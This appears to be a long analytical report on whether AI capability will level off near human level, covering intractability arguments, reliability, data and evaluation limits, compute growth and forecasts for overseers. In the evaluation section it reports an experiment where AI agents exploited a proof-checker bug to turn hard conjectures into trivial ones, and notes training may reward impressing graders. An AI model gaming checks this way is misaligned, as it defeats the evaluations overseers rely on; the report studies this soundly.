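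Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be like a human mind, or even like one of its broad capacities, such as language or reasoning. They argue that building a mind piece by piece would not help, because a fast way to make and join the pieces would also be a fast way to solve the whole problem. In their view, existing systems are "decoys" that seem human-like only until someone tests them rigorously.

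### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof shows something different from what was claimed. D is introduced as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a fast program can sample from. A method that learns human behaviour may fail on the strange distributions in Perfect-vs-Chance, so its existence would not contradict Hirahara's result. The proof does show that no fast method can learn every pattern that a fast program could produce, but computer scientists have known roughly this since 1984.

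Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing human behaviour in the proof with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics would not change, so the proof would also show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, yet neural networks had learned to do this by 2012. The proof would even apply to judging whether a picture's average brightness is above the midpoint of the scale.

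He also compares the argument to a mistake about satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions. Satisfiability is NP-hard in general, but it is easy if each condition involves at most two values. So anyone who wants to show that a particular list is hard has to examine that list. Similarly, a proof about human cognition has to use facts about human behaviour.

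Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learner could exploit, such as the fact that chess players nearly always make legal moves. A learning method with a suitable inductive bias (a built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others) may learn quickly where a blind search would fail. The patterns that defeat every fast learner are quite different. *the subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted* describes a game in which one player secretly chooses a pattern and the other chooses a method to learn it. If the first player can pick a random circuit as the pattern, then under a standard complexity assumption no fast method gets reliable information about it. Nobody has shown that human behaviour is hard to learn in this way.

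Defenders of the theorem could reply that people can follow any algorithm with pen and paper, including an encryption scheme, so human behaviour does contain unlearnable patterns. Guerzhoy answers that if the data include people's written working, the patterns may become easier to learn. If the data leave out a secret key, no learner could predict the coded message, but this is not an interesting limit on AI, because another person without the key couldn't predict it either.

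Van Rooij and her co-authors do stress that D, the behaviour the models learn from, is not completely arbitrary, because a fast program must be able to generate it. In a 2026 reply in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published the theorem, Guerzhoy argues that this rules out too little, since the outputs of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles data irreversibly, would also qualify. According to Neerlandistiek (2024), van Rooij was more cautious in a lecture than in the paper's abstract, saying that the result holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models". That qualification concerns the models, while Guerzhoy's objection concerns D.

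### What the theorem leaves open

Guerzhoy's objection is convincing, so the theorem does not show that human-like AI is intractable. Learning human behaviour might still be intractable for reasons nobody has yet proved, and Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable.

The memory limit K is another weakness. In Hirahara's hard cases, if a perfect program exists, it follows a simple rule, such as whether an odd number of certain positions in x contain a 1. Hirahara points out that ordinary algebra can find a rule that fits the examples. The hard part is deciding whether a very short program can express it. But writing the rule out in full takes only about n bits, one for each position, so a learner with that much memory could handle these cases easily. Large language models have billions of parameters, usually far more memory than they need to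 describe the situation in front of them. Other hardness results cover learners with no limit on program size, but these rest on further assumptions, such as the security of cryptography.

Even if the theorem were corrected, it would not show that AI will stay below human cognition, because it defines success as resembling people. Under that definition, a program fails if it finds a better answer than any person would give. A chess engine can fail to play like a human and still beat every human. Developers can also train systems on data other than human behaviour. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI may get around a shortage of good data by training on its own interactions with simulations and the real world.

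Other results of this kind have similar problems. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys dozens of impossibility claims and finds that some theorems are too specific or rely on unstated assumptions that limit where they apply. The well-known "no free lunch" theorems show that all learning methods do equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely, but the problems people want to solve are not a random sample of all possible problems.

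Guerzhoy uses human evolution to argue against the broadest claim, that AI will never match people by any method. Evolution, a physical process, produced organisms that use language. If this is intractable for any physical process, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Roger Penrose would avoid this dilemma by denying that human thought is ordinary computation, a view he bases on Gödel's incompleteness theorems about the limits of formal proof. For anyone who doesn't share his view, evolution is a good reason to doubt that human-level ability is permanently out of reach. It is much weaker evidence about what the current method can achieve, since evolution had billions of years and did not work from a record of human behaviour.

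### LeCun on world models

The case against the current method is mostly empirical. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that human-level intelligence needs a world model, an internal model that predicts how the world will change, including in response to one's own actions. He thinks language models lack one. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of cause and effect, argues that language models can't reason about interventions.

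Guerzhoy interprets both as arguments about learning. Mathematicians have shown that a large enough neural network can represent a very wide range of mechanisms, probably including a world model. So the question is whether training on text is enough for a network to learn one.

A language model that works out how an unfamiliar environment responds to its actions, and uses this to reach a goal, would be strong evidence against LeCun. GPT-6 Astra has done this in the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, which counts against the idea that systems built around language models cannot form a useful model of a new environment. It is weaker evidence against LeCun's view of the limits of text, because developers now train their leading models on images and by trial and error as well as on text. The games are also much simpler than the physical world, so success at them is little evidence that a model could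 cope there. A better test would be whether a robot can tidy a kitchen it has never seen, including when a drawer sticks or a child walks in.

### Marcus on reliability

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has criticised neural networks for decades. His main practical complaint is that they do well on average but are unreliable, especially when a problem differs from their training data. He proposes combining neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. To show he was wrong, a system would have to make mistakes as rarely as a careful professional, even when someone rewords the task or adds an irrelevant detail.

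On software tasks, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes with 50% reliability, but at only about an hour with 80% reliability.

People often explain unreliability by saying that small errors compound. If a system gets each step right 99.9% of the time and a single mistake ruins the job, it will complete a 1,000-step job only 37% of the time. If this were the whole explanation, a system could do long jobs reliably only if it had a tiny error rate or a good way to catch its own mistakes.

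METR's results do not fit this explanation well. If Claude Opus 4.6 made fatal mistakes at a steady rate, its 80% horizon would have been about 4 hours 40 minutes. METR measured less than a quarter of that, so the model failed many fairly short tasks. GPT-5 was also consistently right or consistently wrong on most of the tasks METR repeated. Much of the unreliability therefore seems to come from particular things a model can't do. Developers may be able to fix these weaknesses one at a time, but Marcus could fairly reply that new ones will keep appearing when the work changes.

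### Continual learning, long context and planning

One of the more specific gaps critics list is continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills after training without losing old ones. Developers usually fix a model's parameters before releasing it, so an assistant that learns an office's filing system on Monday may need its notes to remember it on Tuesday. Saved notes already help a great deal, as the ARC-AGI-3 results show, but those games test learning over a short period. The case for this gap would weaken if an assistant got steadily better at a job over several months through its own experience, without its developer retraining it and without getting worse at other work. Published benchmarks rarely test anything like this, so there is little evidence either way.

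Long context is the ability to use a large amount of material at once. A model may accept a whole book and still miss a detail in chapter 3 that changes the meaning of chapter 20. Large projects whose parts stay consistent with one another would be evidence against this gap, and some such evidence now exists. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI project that translated Bun, a software package of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. This is impressive, but translation is a favourable case because the original program shows what each part of the new one should do. A stronger test would be a new project of the same size whose requirements change halfway through.

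Robust planning means choosing a sequence of steps, noticing when the plan is failing and changing it. AI systems have done this in unfamiliar games and in software tasks that take people many hours, so the claim that they cannot plan at all is out of date. They have also produced new mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list hundreds of AI-written manuscripts, many of them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each proof. The claim that their planning is fragile has held up better. Consistent success at long, messy projects with unclear goals and uncooperative people, such as organising a school's move to a new building, would count against it. METR's agents did substantially worse when people judged their software work as a whole, which suggests that AI has not yet reached such consistency even in software, where it is strong.

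### What an overseer needs to know

The claim that AI will never match people by any method matters little to an overseer, who has to plan for the next few years. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system in 2026 gains nothing from knowing that some other system might surpass its doctors in 2080.

Whether an AI understands what it produces matters when it affects how the system behaves. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, even in principle. If that kind of understanding made no difference to the output, no test of the output could detect it. But a system can also give the right answers for the wrong reasons, which is a practical problem. An AI might detect pneumonia partly by recognising the portable scanner that a hospital uses for its sickest patients. Its answers would look excellent until the hospital replaced the scanner. An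 overseer can check for this by testing the system on scans from other machines, without first settling what understanding is.

Another approach is to look inside the network for the rule it uses. *Complexity-theoretic limits on ANN reverse-engineering*, by one of the theorem's co-authors, applies complexity theory to this kind of inspection. The same caution applies as with the theorem, because a method that can't be fast for every possible network may still work well on the hospital's.

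The claim about the current method is the most useful of the three for an overseer, because it suggests which tasks people will still be skilled enough to check better than the AI can do them. If AI stays weak at robust planning, for example, an experienced project manager can expect to find errors in its plans. Genewein and colleagues think the current method could reach its natural limits by the end of this decade.

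But developers keep changing the current method, adding images, tools, saved notes and training by trial and error, so an argument about models that only predict text may not apply to the system an organisation buys next year. A project manager is therefore better off relying on a claim about a particular system and task, such as "this assistant still misses scheduling conflicts that our staff would catch".

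## Weighing the case for levelling off near human ability and for going past it

It would be an odd coincidence if AI stopped improving at about human level, unless something ties its ability to people's. Four things might create such a tie: AI systems learn from material that people produced, they inherit human concepts, people grade their work, and in some tasks good human performance may already be close to the best possible.

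### The data wall

Developers first train a language model to predict text, most of which people wrote. Models have grown faster than the supply of new text worth training on, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Pictures, sound and video will last longer, but people may not produce those fast enough either. A shortage of data would slow progress at any level, but reliance on human data could also cause AI to level off near human ability, because a model that only imitates people has no examples of work better than the best human work.

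Models can also write their own training text. But if each generation learns only from the unimproved output of the last, errors build up, and performance levels off or gets worse. Developers can avoid this by improving the output before they train on it. Suppose a model writes 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and a program keeps the two that are correct. The next model trains on those two, solves similar problems more often and can start on harder ones. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for board games, became better than any person in a similar way, without training on human games. Its search found better moves than its neural network would have picked without searching, and the network then learned to pick those moves.

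Simulations are another source of training data, since more computing power produces more simulated experience. An earlier Google DeepMind report, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), cites a detailed study that projected enough data for the largest training runs to keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. Genewein and colleagues think the data wall may slow progress without stopping it.

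These remedies all need a way to tell good work from bad, such as a proof checker or the rules of Go. Writing 100 versions of a funeral speech is little help unless someone can pick the best. So the data wall is a weak reason to expect AI to level off near human ability in mathematics or software, but a stronger one in fields where only people can judge the work.

### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of Genewein's report, has a deeper objection, a hypothesis called the abstraction barrier. He argues that computation only manipulates symbols, and that an agent with experience of the world first has to connect those symbols to reality, as people did when they formed concepts such as force. A language model inherits the concepts and may combine them faster than anyone, but on this view it can't add to them.

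In a thought experiment, Genewein and colleagues consider a modern model trained on as much text as usual, but with its scientific content limited to what people knew before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

This intuition is weaker evidence than it seems, though most people will probably share it. Nobody can run the experiment as described, because people had written far too little before Newton. The comparison is also unfair to the model, which has to reach general relativity alone, using only a library. No individual alive in 1650 could have reached it either. It took many generations of people with telescopes, laboratories and one another's books.

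Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested testing a shorter leap by giving an AI the information Einstein had in the early 1900s and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity. He said in 2025 that existing systems could not do this.

AI's record so far is consistent with the abstraction barrier but does not establish it. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity: combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing way of thinking, and creating a new one. Genewein and colleagues place most of AI's achievements, including new theorems, in the first two. But the third kind is rare among people too, so its absence after a few years of capable AI is not strong evidence of a barrier.

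AI could get past the barrier by learning from measurements instead of descriptions. Shah and colleagues argue that AlphaFold's intuition about proteins already far exceeds any person's. But a system that forms new concepts still has to test them against the world, and chemical reactions and biological processes take time. AI would then advance at the pace of experimental science, which is slower than computing but does not stop at human level.

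A barrier that limited AI to human concepts would have an advantage for overseers. The system might write an argument too long for anyone to read, but each step would be in familiar terms. A system that had formed its own concepts from sensor data might produce a short argument that nobody understood.

### The evaluation problem

If graders can't recognise work better than their own, test scores may hide an AI's progress, and its ability may also level off. Training by trial and error rewards whatever earns high marks. If brilliant work earns the same mark as good work, training does not reward the improvement, and the system may learn to impress the graders instead.

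Automatic graders have their own weaknesses. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. When the agents got stuck, one found a bug in the proof checker that let it rewrite a problem as a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Without being told to, some agents pointed out the cheating to the others, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The researchers thought these whistleblowers could have contained the problem if they had been able to punish cheats or call in a person. Mathematics is one of the easiest subjects to grade automatically, so this failure is a bad sign for other subjects.

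AI systems can get feedback without a human grader. Chess engines can play each other, and the better one wins. One AI can set problems for another to solve. Developers can also reward real outcomes, such as scientific discoveries, but these are rare and slow. Genewein and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to build a practical test of general ability beyond the human level.

This seems the strongest argument for parity, partly because it also weakens the main remedy for the data wall. It applies more to some tasks than others. An AI that learns contract drafting from senior lawyers' grades may level off at about their standard, while the same AI goes on to prove theorems no mathematician could. The limit on its drafting would rise if developers could train it on what happened to the contracts, such as which ones ended in a dispute. Such limits are hardest to raise where results are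 slow to appear, depend heavily on luck or never become known.

### Tasks with little room for improvement

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but over decades. They base this partly on the argument that few real-world tasks are like chess, where human limitations leave machines much room to do better. In other tasks, they say, much of the error comes from chance, and people are already close to the best possible performance. Their examples are forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own interests. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at either task.

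The mathematics of forecasting shows what they mean. A common way to grade a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event's chance, given everything a forecaster could know, is p and the forecast is q, then

expected score = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Skill can reduce only the first part of the expected score. If p is 70% and a good human forecaster says 60%, the expected score is 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.22. A perfect forecaster would get 0.21, which is hardly better.

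The weakness of this argument is that p depends on the available information. If a machine reads every local newspaper before an election and finds evidence that justifies a forecast of 90%, the part due to chance falls from 0.21 to 0.09. So people are near the limit only if they already use most of the information that matters.

In 2026, an AI system reportedly won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a tournament for forecasting current events. If so, AI can compete with strong human forecasters, but luck affects the results of a single season, and first place does not show how far ahead the winner was. A better test of the prediction would compare the same system with the combined forecasts of a skilled team over several seasons.

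The evidence on persuasion is more damaging. Hackenburg and colleagues, in the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that they meant persuading people to act against their own interests, and their essay notes that people often give to charity willingly. Their exact prediction may therefore still be right, but persuasion in general is a poor example of a task where people are near the limit of what is possible.

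The case for levelling off near human ability is stronger for tasks with a clear maximum. A careful typist already gets nearly every word of a clear recording right, so a machine can be faster and cheaper but not much more accurate. An overseer can estimate the room left for improvement by asking how much the best people's answers differ from one another or from the eventual result, and how much of that difference comes from missing information.

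### Google DeepMind's "no human ceiling" assumption

Shah and colleagues base their safety plans on the assumption that AI will keep improving at a task after it matches the most capable person. They support this assumption with three claims.

The first argument that AI will go past human ability is that it already has at several tasks, including board games and predicting the shapes of proteins. These examples show that human ability is not a limit on every task. However, they all have a clear measure of success, so they are weak evidence about tasks where the evaluation problem is worst.

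The second argument is that AI is becoming more general, so superhuman ability should spread to more tasks. Shah and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 as evidence, a 2024 model that ranked among the top 500 American students in a mathematics qualifying contest. The claim looks stronger now, as GPT-6 Astra has reached the limit of much harder mathematics tests and does well at unfamiliar puzzle games. But the claim is still an extrapolation from tasks that are easy to score.

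Third, they looked for a principled reason why progress would stop at human level and found none, though they admit that this evidence is "somewhat anecdotal". Lerchner has since proposed the abstraction barrier, which would be such a reason if it were real.

These claims justify preparing for AI that outperforms its overseers, which is how Shah and colleagues use them. They don't show that AI will outperform its overseers at every task.

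Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, adds that human ability was never general, though people tend to overlook the tasks no person can learn. His examples include estimating someone's face from a recording of their voice, recovering a password from the sound of typing, and telling whether someone smokes from a photograph of their retina. Specialised AI systems had done all of these to some extent by 2020. Evolution fitted people for a narrow range of problems, so there is no obvious reason for machine ability to level off near the human level.

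Yampolskiy goes too far when he concludes that AGI and superintelligence are the same. He gets this result by defining AGI as a system that can learn anything any other agent can learn, which requires far more than matching a typical person.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

If people aren't the natural top of the scale, it would help to have a scale that doesn't depend on them. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one in 2007. They define an agent's intelligence as its average performance over every task that a computer could simulate, with more weight on simpler tasks:

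Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, a world with a rule for giving out rewards. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment. Σ adds up the results for all such environments.

Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment that needs 10 bits counts four times as much as one that needs 12. An agent gains as much from 0.1 more reward in the first as from 0.4 more in the second.

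The formula gives human performance no special status. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of what it has seen, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the best expected reward. People and machines all score lower.

Nobody can calculate these scores because no program can compute K for every environment. AIXI can't run on a real computer for similar reasons. Programs can approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but the simplest ones need enormous increases for small gains. The ranking of agents may also depend on the programming language used to measure K, and a machine could raise its score by getting better at tasks nobody cares about.

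Predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it, so Genewein and colleagues see training a large model to predict varied data as a rough, practical version of how AIXI learns. This gives some support to the view that current methods could make AI much more capable, but they call the argument neither complete nor conclusive. The Legg-Hutter measure makes it implausible that intelligence as such has a ceiling at human level, but it can't be used to predict whether engineers will build a system that exceeds that level.

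### Speed, memory and copying

Digital systems have some advantages that people can't gain through study. A language model can take in several books in seconds and hold far more in memory than a person. More computing power lets it work faster or consider more possibilities at once, although each increase may help less than the last. The most important advantage may be that a company can copy a trained model, with everything it has learned, as often as its computers allow, whereas a hospital needs years to train a second surgeon as good as its first. The copies can then share what they learn from separate jobs.

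These advantages grow as computers improve, but they also have drawbacks. Identical copies are likely to make the same mistakes. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, argues that people form deep concepts partly because they communicate so slowly, which forces them to compress what they know. A machine that can exchange huge amounts of raw data may have less need for such concepts and may never form them.

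### Growth in effective compute

"Compute" is the amount of calculation available to train and run AI. Effective compute also counts improvements in algorithms, because a method that needs a third of the calculation has the same effect as three times as many chips. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth rates:

1.5 (better hardware per dollar) × 2.5 (more spending on hardware) × 3 (more efficient algorithms) = 11.25

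They round this down to tenfold a year. They acknowledge considerable uncertainty in each rate, and the errors multiply when the rates are multiplied together. Estimates of algorithmic progress differ the most. The table uses estimates of that rate from their report and from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), and keeps the other two rates the same.

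| What the algorithm estimate covers | Algorithmic gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage of training, for the largest models | 2.5 times | About 9 times | About 72,000 times |
| Genewein and colleagues' main assumption | 3 times | About 11 times | About 180,000 times |
| Recent models, across many benchmarks | 6 times | About 23 times | About 5.8 million times |
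| All stages of training | 10 times | About 38 times | About 74 million times |

These estimates measure somewhat different things, so the table shows only a rough range. Even so, the bottom row is about 1,000 times the top one after five years. The spending assumption is demanding, because growth of 2.5 times a year means a nearly hundredfold increase in five years. If AI doesn't earn enough to pay for that, or governments restrict it after an accident, growth will slow.

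AI ability does not rise in proportion to compute. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score, and the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues use imply that ten times the compute adds about 15 points. Even if compute multiplied rapidly, the index would therefore rise steadily rather than explosively. Nobody knows how many points separate parity with humans from superintelligence, or whether the index would still be a meaningful measure at that level.

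### Superhuman groups of human-level systems

If individual AI systems level off near the level of capable people but effective compute keeps growing, developers could run more copies, and run them faster. Genewein and colleagues cite a rough estimate that the number of AI workers could grow 25-fold a year. At that rate, a company that starts with 1,000 would have more than 15 million after three years.

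A large group, such as the staff of a hospital or car factory, can outperform its individual members. AI groups might also waste less effort than human ones. A human chief executive can't talk to 50,000 employees, so information passes through layers of managers and loses detail. An AI in that position could exchange messages with every worker. Genewein and colleagues think AI organisations are unlikely to level off near human ability, even if each member does.

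How much a group gains depends on the task. If one system has a 1% chance of finding the answer to a problem, and 500 systems try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%

But this only helps if someone can recognise the right answer among 500 candidates, so the group benefits most when answers are much easier to check than to find (a large verification gap).

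The attempts also have to be independent, which is doubtful for copies of one model. GPT-5 failed some of METR's tasks on every attempt, and running 500 copies doesn't help if the model has no chance at a task. Different instructions or training may give the group more variety, but researchers don't yet know how much this helps. One agent's false but convincing claim can also spread through the whole group.

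Even if each AI system only matches human ability, a group of them could achieve superhuman results, and may produce far more work than an overseer has time to check.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Ability could rise much faster if AI improved the research that produces it. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, better AI does better research, which produces still better AI. Progress might not keep accelerating, even if AI did all the research, because each discovery may make the next one harder. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that maintaining the historical rate of progress in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. If AI could do those researchers' work, tenfold yearly growth in effective compute would provide 18 times as many AI researchers in about 15 months, though they would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

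Cunningham and colleagues work out when the loop would be strong enough to speed up AI progress by itself, without any growth in human staff or computing hardware. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires that

R × E × C > 1

R, E and C are elasticities. Each is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. R, the return to research, is how much algorithms improve when research effort increases. E is how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable. C is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

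Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set R at 1. Studies of how compute affects the Epoch index put C at about 6.5. The acceleration sustains itself only if the product of R, C and E exceeds 1, so each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15%. Their rough estimate since the launch of coding agents is 9%, which gives a product of about 0.6. AI is therefore probably helping its own development, but not enough for the acceleration to sustain itself.

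This conclusion is fragile. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the highest estimate in the table, R rises to about 2.1 and the threshold for E falls to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. With the lowest estimate, the threshold rises to about 18%. Research effort may also have grown faster than the calculation assumes, which would lower R and make the condition harder to meet. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months.

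The 9% figure is uncertain because it relies on what engineers report. Technical workers surveyed by METR thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while the figure in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview was about four times. Anthropic's engineers were also merging about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues find these numbers hard to interpret but think the upward trend is clear, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

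In developers' own tests, AI generally does better than people who have 8 to 40 hours to make a program run faster or score higher, but it often fails at complex debugging. This matters because a research process is limited by its slowest part. If two steps use equal amounts of computing and AI almost eliminates the computing needed for one, the whole process becomes only about twice as efficient. Progress would speed up and then stall until AI could improve the other step. Some improvements also have a low limit. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

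The acceleration might also be confined to certain domains. AI could get rapidly better at optimising algorithms, mathematics and coding, where results are easy to check, without improving much at negotiation or medical judgement. Cunningham and colleagues model this as a split between "narrow" abilities, which feed back into AI research, and "broad" ones, which affect the wider economy. An explosion in narrow abilities would not guarantee one in broad abilities, so a hospital could not conclude from even dramatic news about self-improvement that its diagnostic tool was about to surpass its doctors.

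Waiting for progress to speed up visibly is also risky. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a "reproduction number" for AI research, like the one for an epidemic. If the number is 0.6, each improvement leads to further improvements 0.6 times as large, and the gains die out after adding up to 2.5 times the first one. If it is above 1, the gains keep growing. In the paper's model, AI development could pass 1 before anyone sees progress speed up, and progress can also be fast while the number stays below 1. Speed alone is therefore a poor warning sign, and an overseer would learn more by directly measuring how much each new model contributes to the next.

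### Limits that bind any system

Physics limits all computing, but it will not hold AI at human level. Signals can't travel faster than light, and erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Systems built today are far from these limits. Shah and colleagues cite a calculation that computing power could not keep doubling every 18 months beyond 2250.

Logic and mathematics set limits too. No program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. This limit applies to both an AI and the tools used to oversee it. Perfect chess would require a search too large for any realistic computer, so even a superintelligence could not prove that it always played the best move, though it could still beat everyone. Like NP-hardness, these limits leave room for good approximate solutions, so we can't infer from them whether AI could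 cure ageing, for example.

Ignorance and time are more practical constraints. A system can't predict next month's weather precisely from imprecise measurements, however intelligent it is. It also has to wait for any process it can't simulate accurately. An AI might propose the dementia drugs in an afternoon, but if no simulation can stand in for a human body, people will still have to wait decades to find out whether the drugs work.

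## Forecasting which outcome arrives and when

AGI forecasts have no track record, because none has yet been resolved in a way that everyone accepts. There is better evidence about individual tasks, which are what overseers need to forecast anyway.

### How long earlier crossings took

Chess programs took about 49 years to go from roughly the level of a human beginner, in 1957, to a higher rating than any person, in 2006, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but one match does not show which player is stronger overall. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, therefore used the year when a program's rating (2902) first exceeded Kasparov's (2851). The 1957 date is less certain because it comes from a graph whose author gave no source.

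The 1957 chess program had a rating of about 800, so chess programs gained an average of 43 points a year while they were within the human range. From 2006 to 2020 they gained about 47 a year. Their progress therefore didn't level off near human ability or suddenly speed up after passing it.

Go programs took more than 30 years to progress from beginner level to surpassing the best human player. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that they were already better than beginners by 1987 and passed the best player in 2017.

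AI crossed the human range much faster in image recognition. In tests on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, an answer counts as correct if any of five guesses at a picture's category is right. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that AI took three years, from 2012 to 2015, to go from the level of untrained people to that of trained ones.

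Part of the difference comes from how much practice the people had. A chess champion has practised since childhood, whereas the trained person on ImageNet was the better of two researchers who had learned the categories for the test. Nobody sorts these photographs for a career, so we don't know how well a lifelong expert would do. If such experts existed, the human range would be wider and AI would probably have taken longer to cross it.

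All three cases are also tasks with clear scoring that AI eventually mastered. A task that AI never masters has no crossing time, so it can't appear in a list like this. The figures can help estimate how long a crossing takes if it happens, but they aren't evidence that one will happen in a task such as mediating between neighbours.

### Why a crossing can be quick

A simple model helps to explain the speed. Suppose that people's error rate stays fixed while the AI's falls by the same percentage every year. The time the AI takes to get from the untrained to the trained human level is then

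years = ln(untrained error / trained error) / −ln(1 − yearly fall)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The best system in the 2010 ImageNet contest had an error rate of 28.2%. The figure was 15.3% in 2012, and a system in 2015 reached 4.5%. From 2010 to 2015 the error rate fell by an average of about 31% a year. The five untrained people whom AI Impacts tested had a median error rate of 19%, and the trained person's was 5.1%, so

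years = ln(19 / 5.1) / −ln(0.69) ≈ 3.6

This is close to the three years AI Impacts found. Untrained people made about four times as many errors as the trained person. If they had made 100 times as many, the same rate of progress would have taken more than 12 years to close the gap.

The model also shows why a crossing can take people by surprise. An organisation that cares only about accuracy has no reason to use the AI while its own staff make fewer errors. After the crossing, the AI's error rate halves in a little under two years, removing half of the remaining errors, so years of steady progress would look like a sudden jump. In practice, organisations often adopt AI earlier because it is cheap, and progress is less regular than in the model. On ImageNet, for example, it slowed after 2015.

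An overseer can make the same calculation for a particular job. Suppose a benefits office finds mistakes in 12% of an AI's draft decisions and in 4% of its caseworkers' drafts. If the AI's error rate falls by 30% a year, the AI will match the caseworkers in about three years; at 15% a year, it will take nearly seven. The office can make this estimate only if it checks its caseworkers' drafts as carefully as the AI's.

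### Extending the time horizon

For many tasks, forecasters have no error rates to extrapolate, so they often use METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task a model can complete. The 50% horizon for software tasks doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but progress has been faster recently. METR's January 2026 update gave a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the doubling time at roughly four months.

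It is unclear whether the faster rate will last. The online post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and predicts that a slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027. It argues that developers have been rapidly increasing the computing they use for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and that this growth has to slow once reinforcement learning accounts for a large share of their total computing.

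The OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar estimate. By that estimate, computing for this kind of training was growing about tenfold a year, but it would approach the total available for training in 2026 and then grow only about fourfold a year. METR's recent measurements are too uncertain to show whether a slowdown has begun.

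The choice of doubling time makes a large difference to a forecast:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

In spring 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Going from 16 hours to a working month, about 167 hours, takes about 3.4 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, that takes about 13.5 months, and AI would be able to complete month-long software tasks half the time by spring 2027. If it doubles every seven months, AI would reach that point in about 24 months, by spring 2028.

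The required success rate matters just as much. An 80% horizon of 3.1 hours would have to double almost six times, which would take about 23 months even at the faster rate, and one job in five would still fail.

These dates apply to software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Hobbs and colleagues also give figures from a 2025 METR study for other kinds of tasks. The last column of the table extends each trend to 167 hours.

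| Task | Longest task at 50% success in 2025 | Doubling time | Time to reach 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 12 hours | 2.5 months | 9 months |
| Competition mathematics | 2 hours | 2.9 months | 1.5 years |
| Software engineering | 2.3 hours | 7 months | 3.6 years |
| Using a computer by sight | 1.8 minutes | 4 months | 4 years |
| Finding things on websites | 2.5 minutes | 5 months | 5 years |
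| Handling objects in a simulation | 1.8 minutes | 6 months | 6 years |
| Driving without human help | 1.6 hours | 20 months | 11 years |

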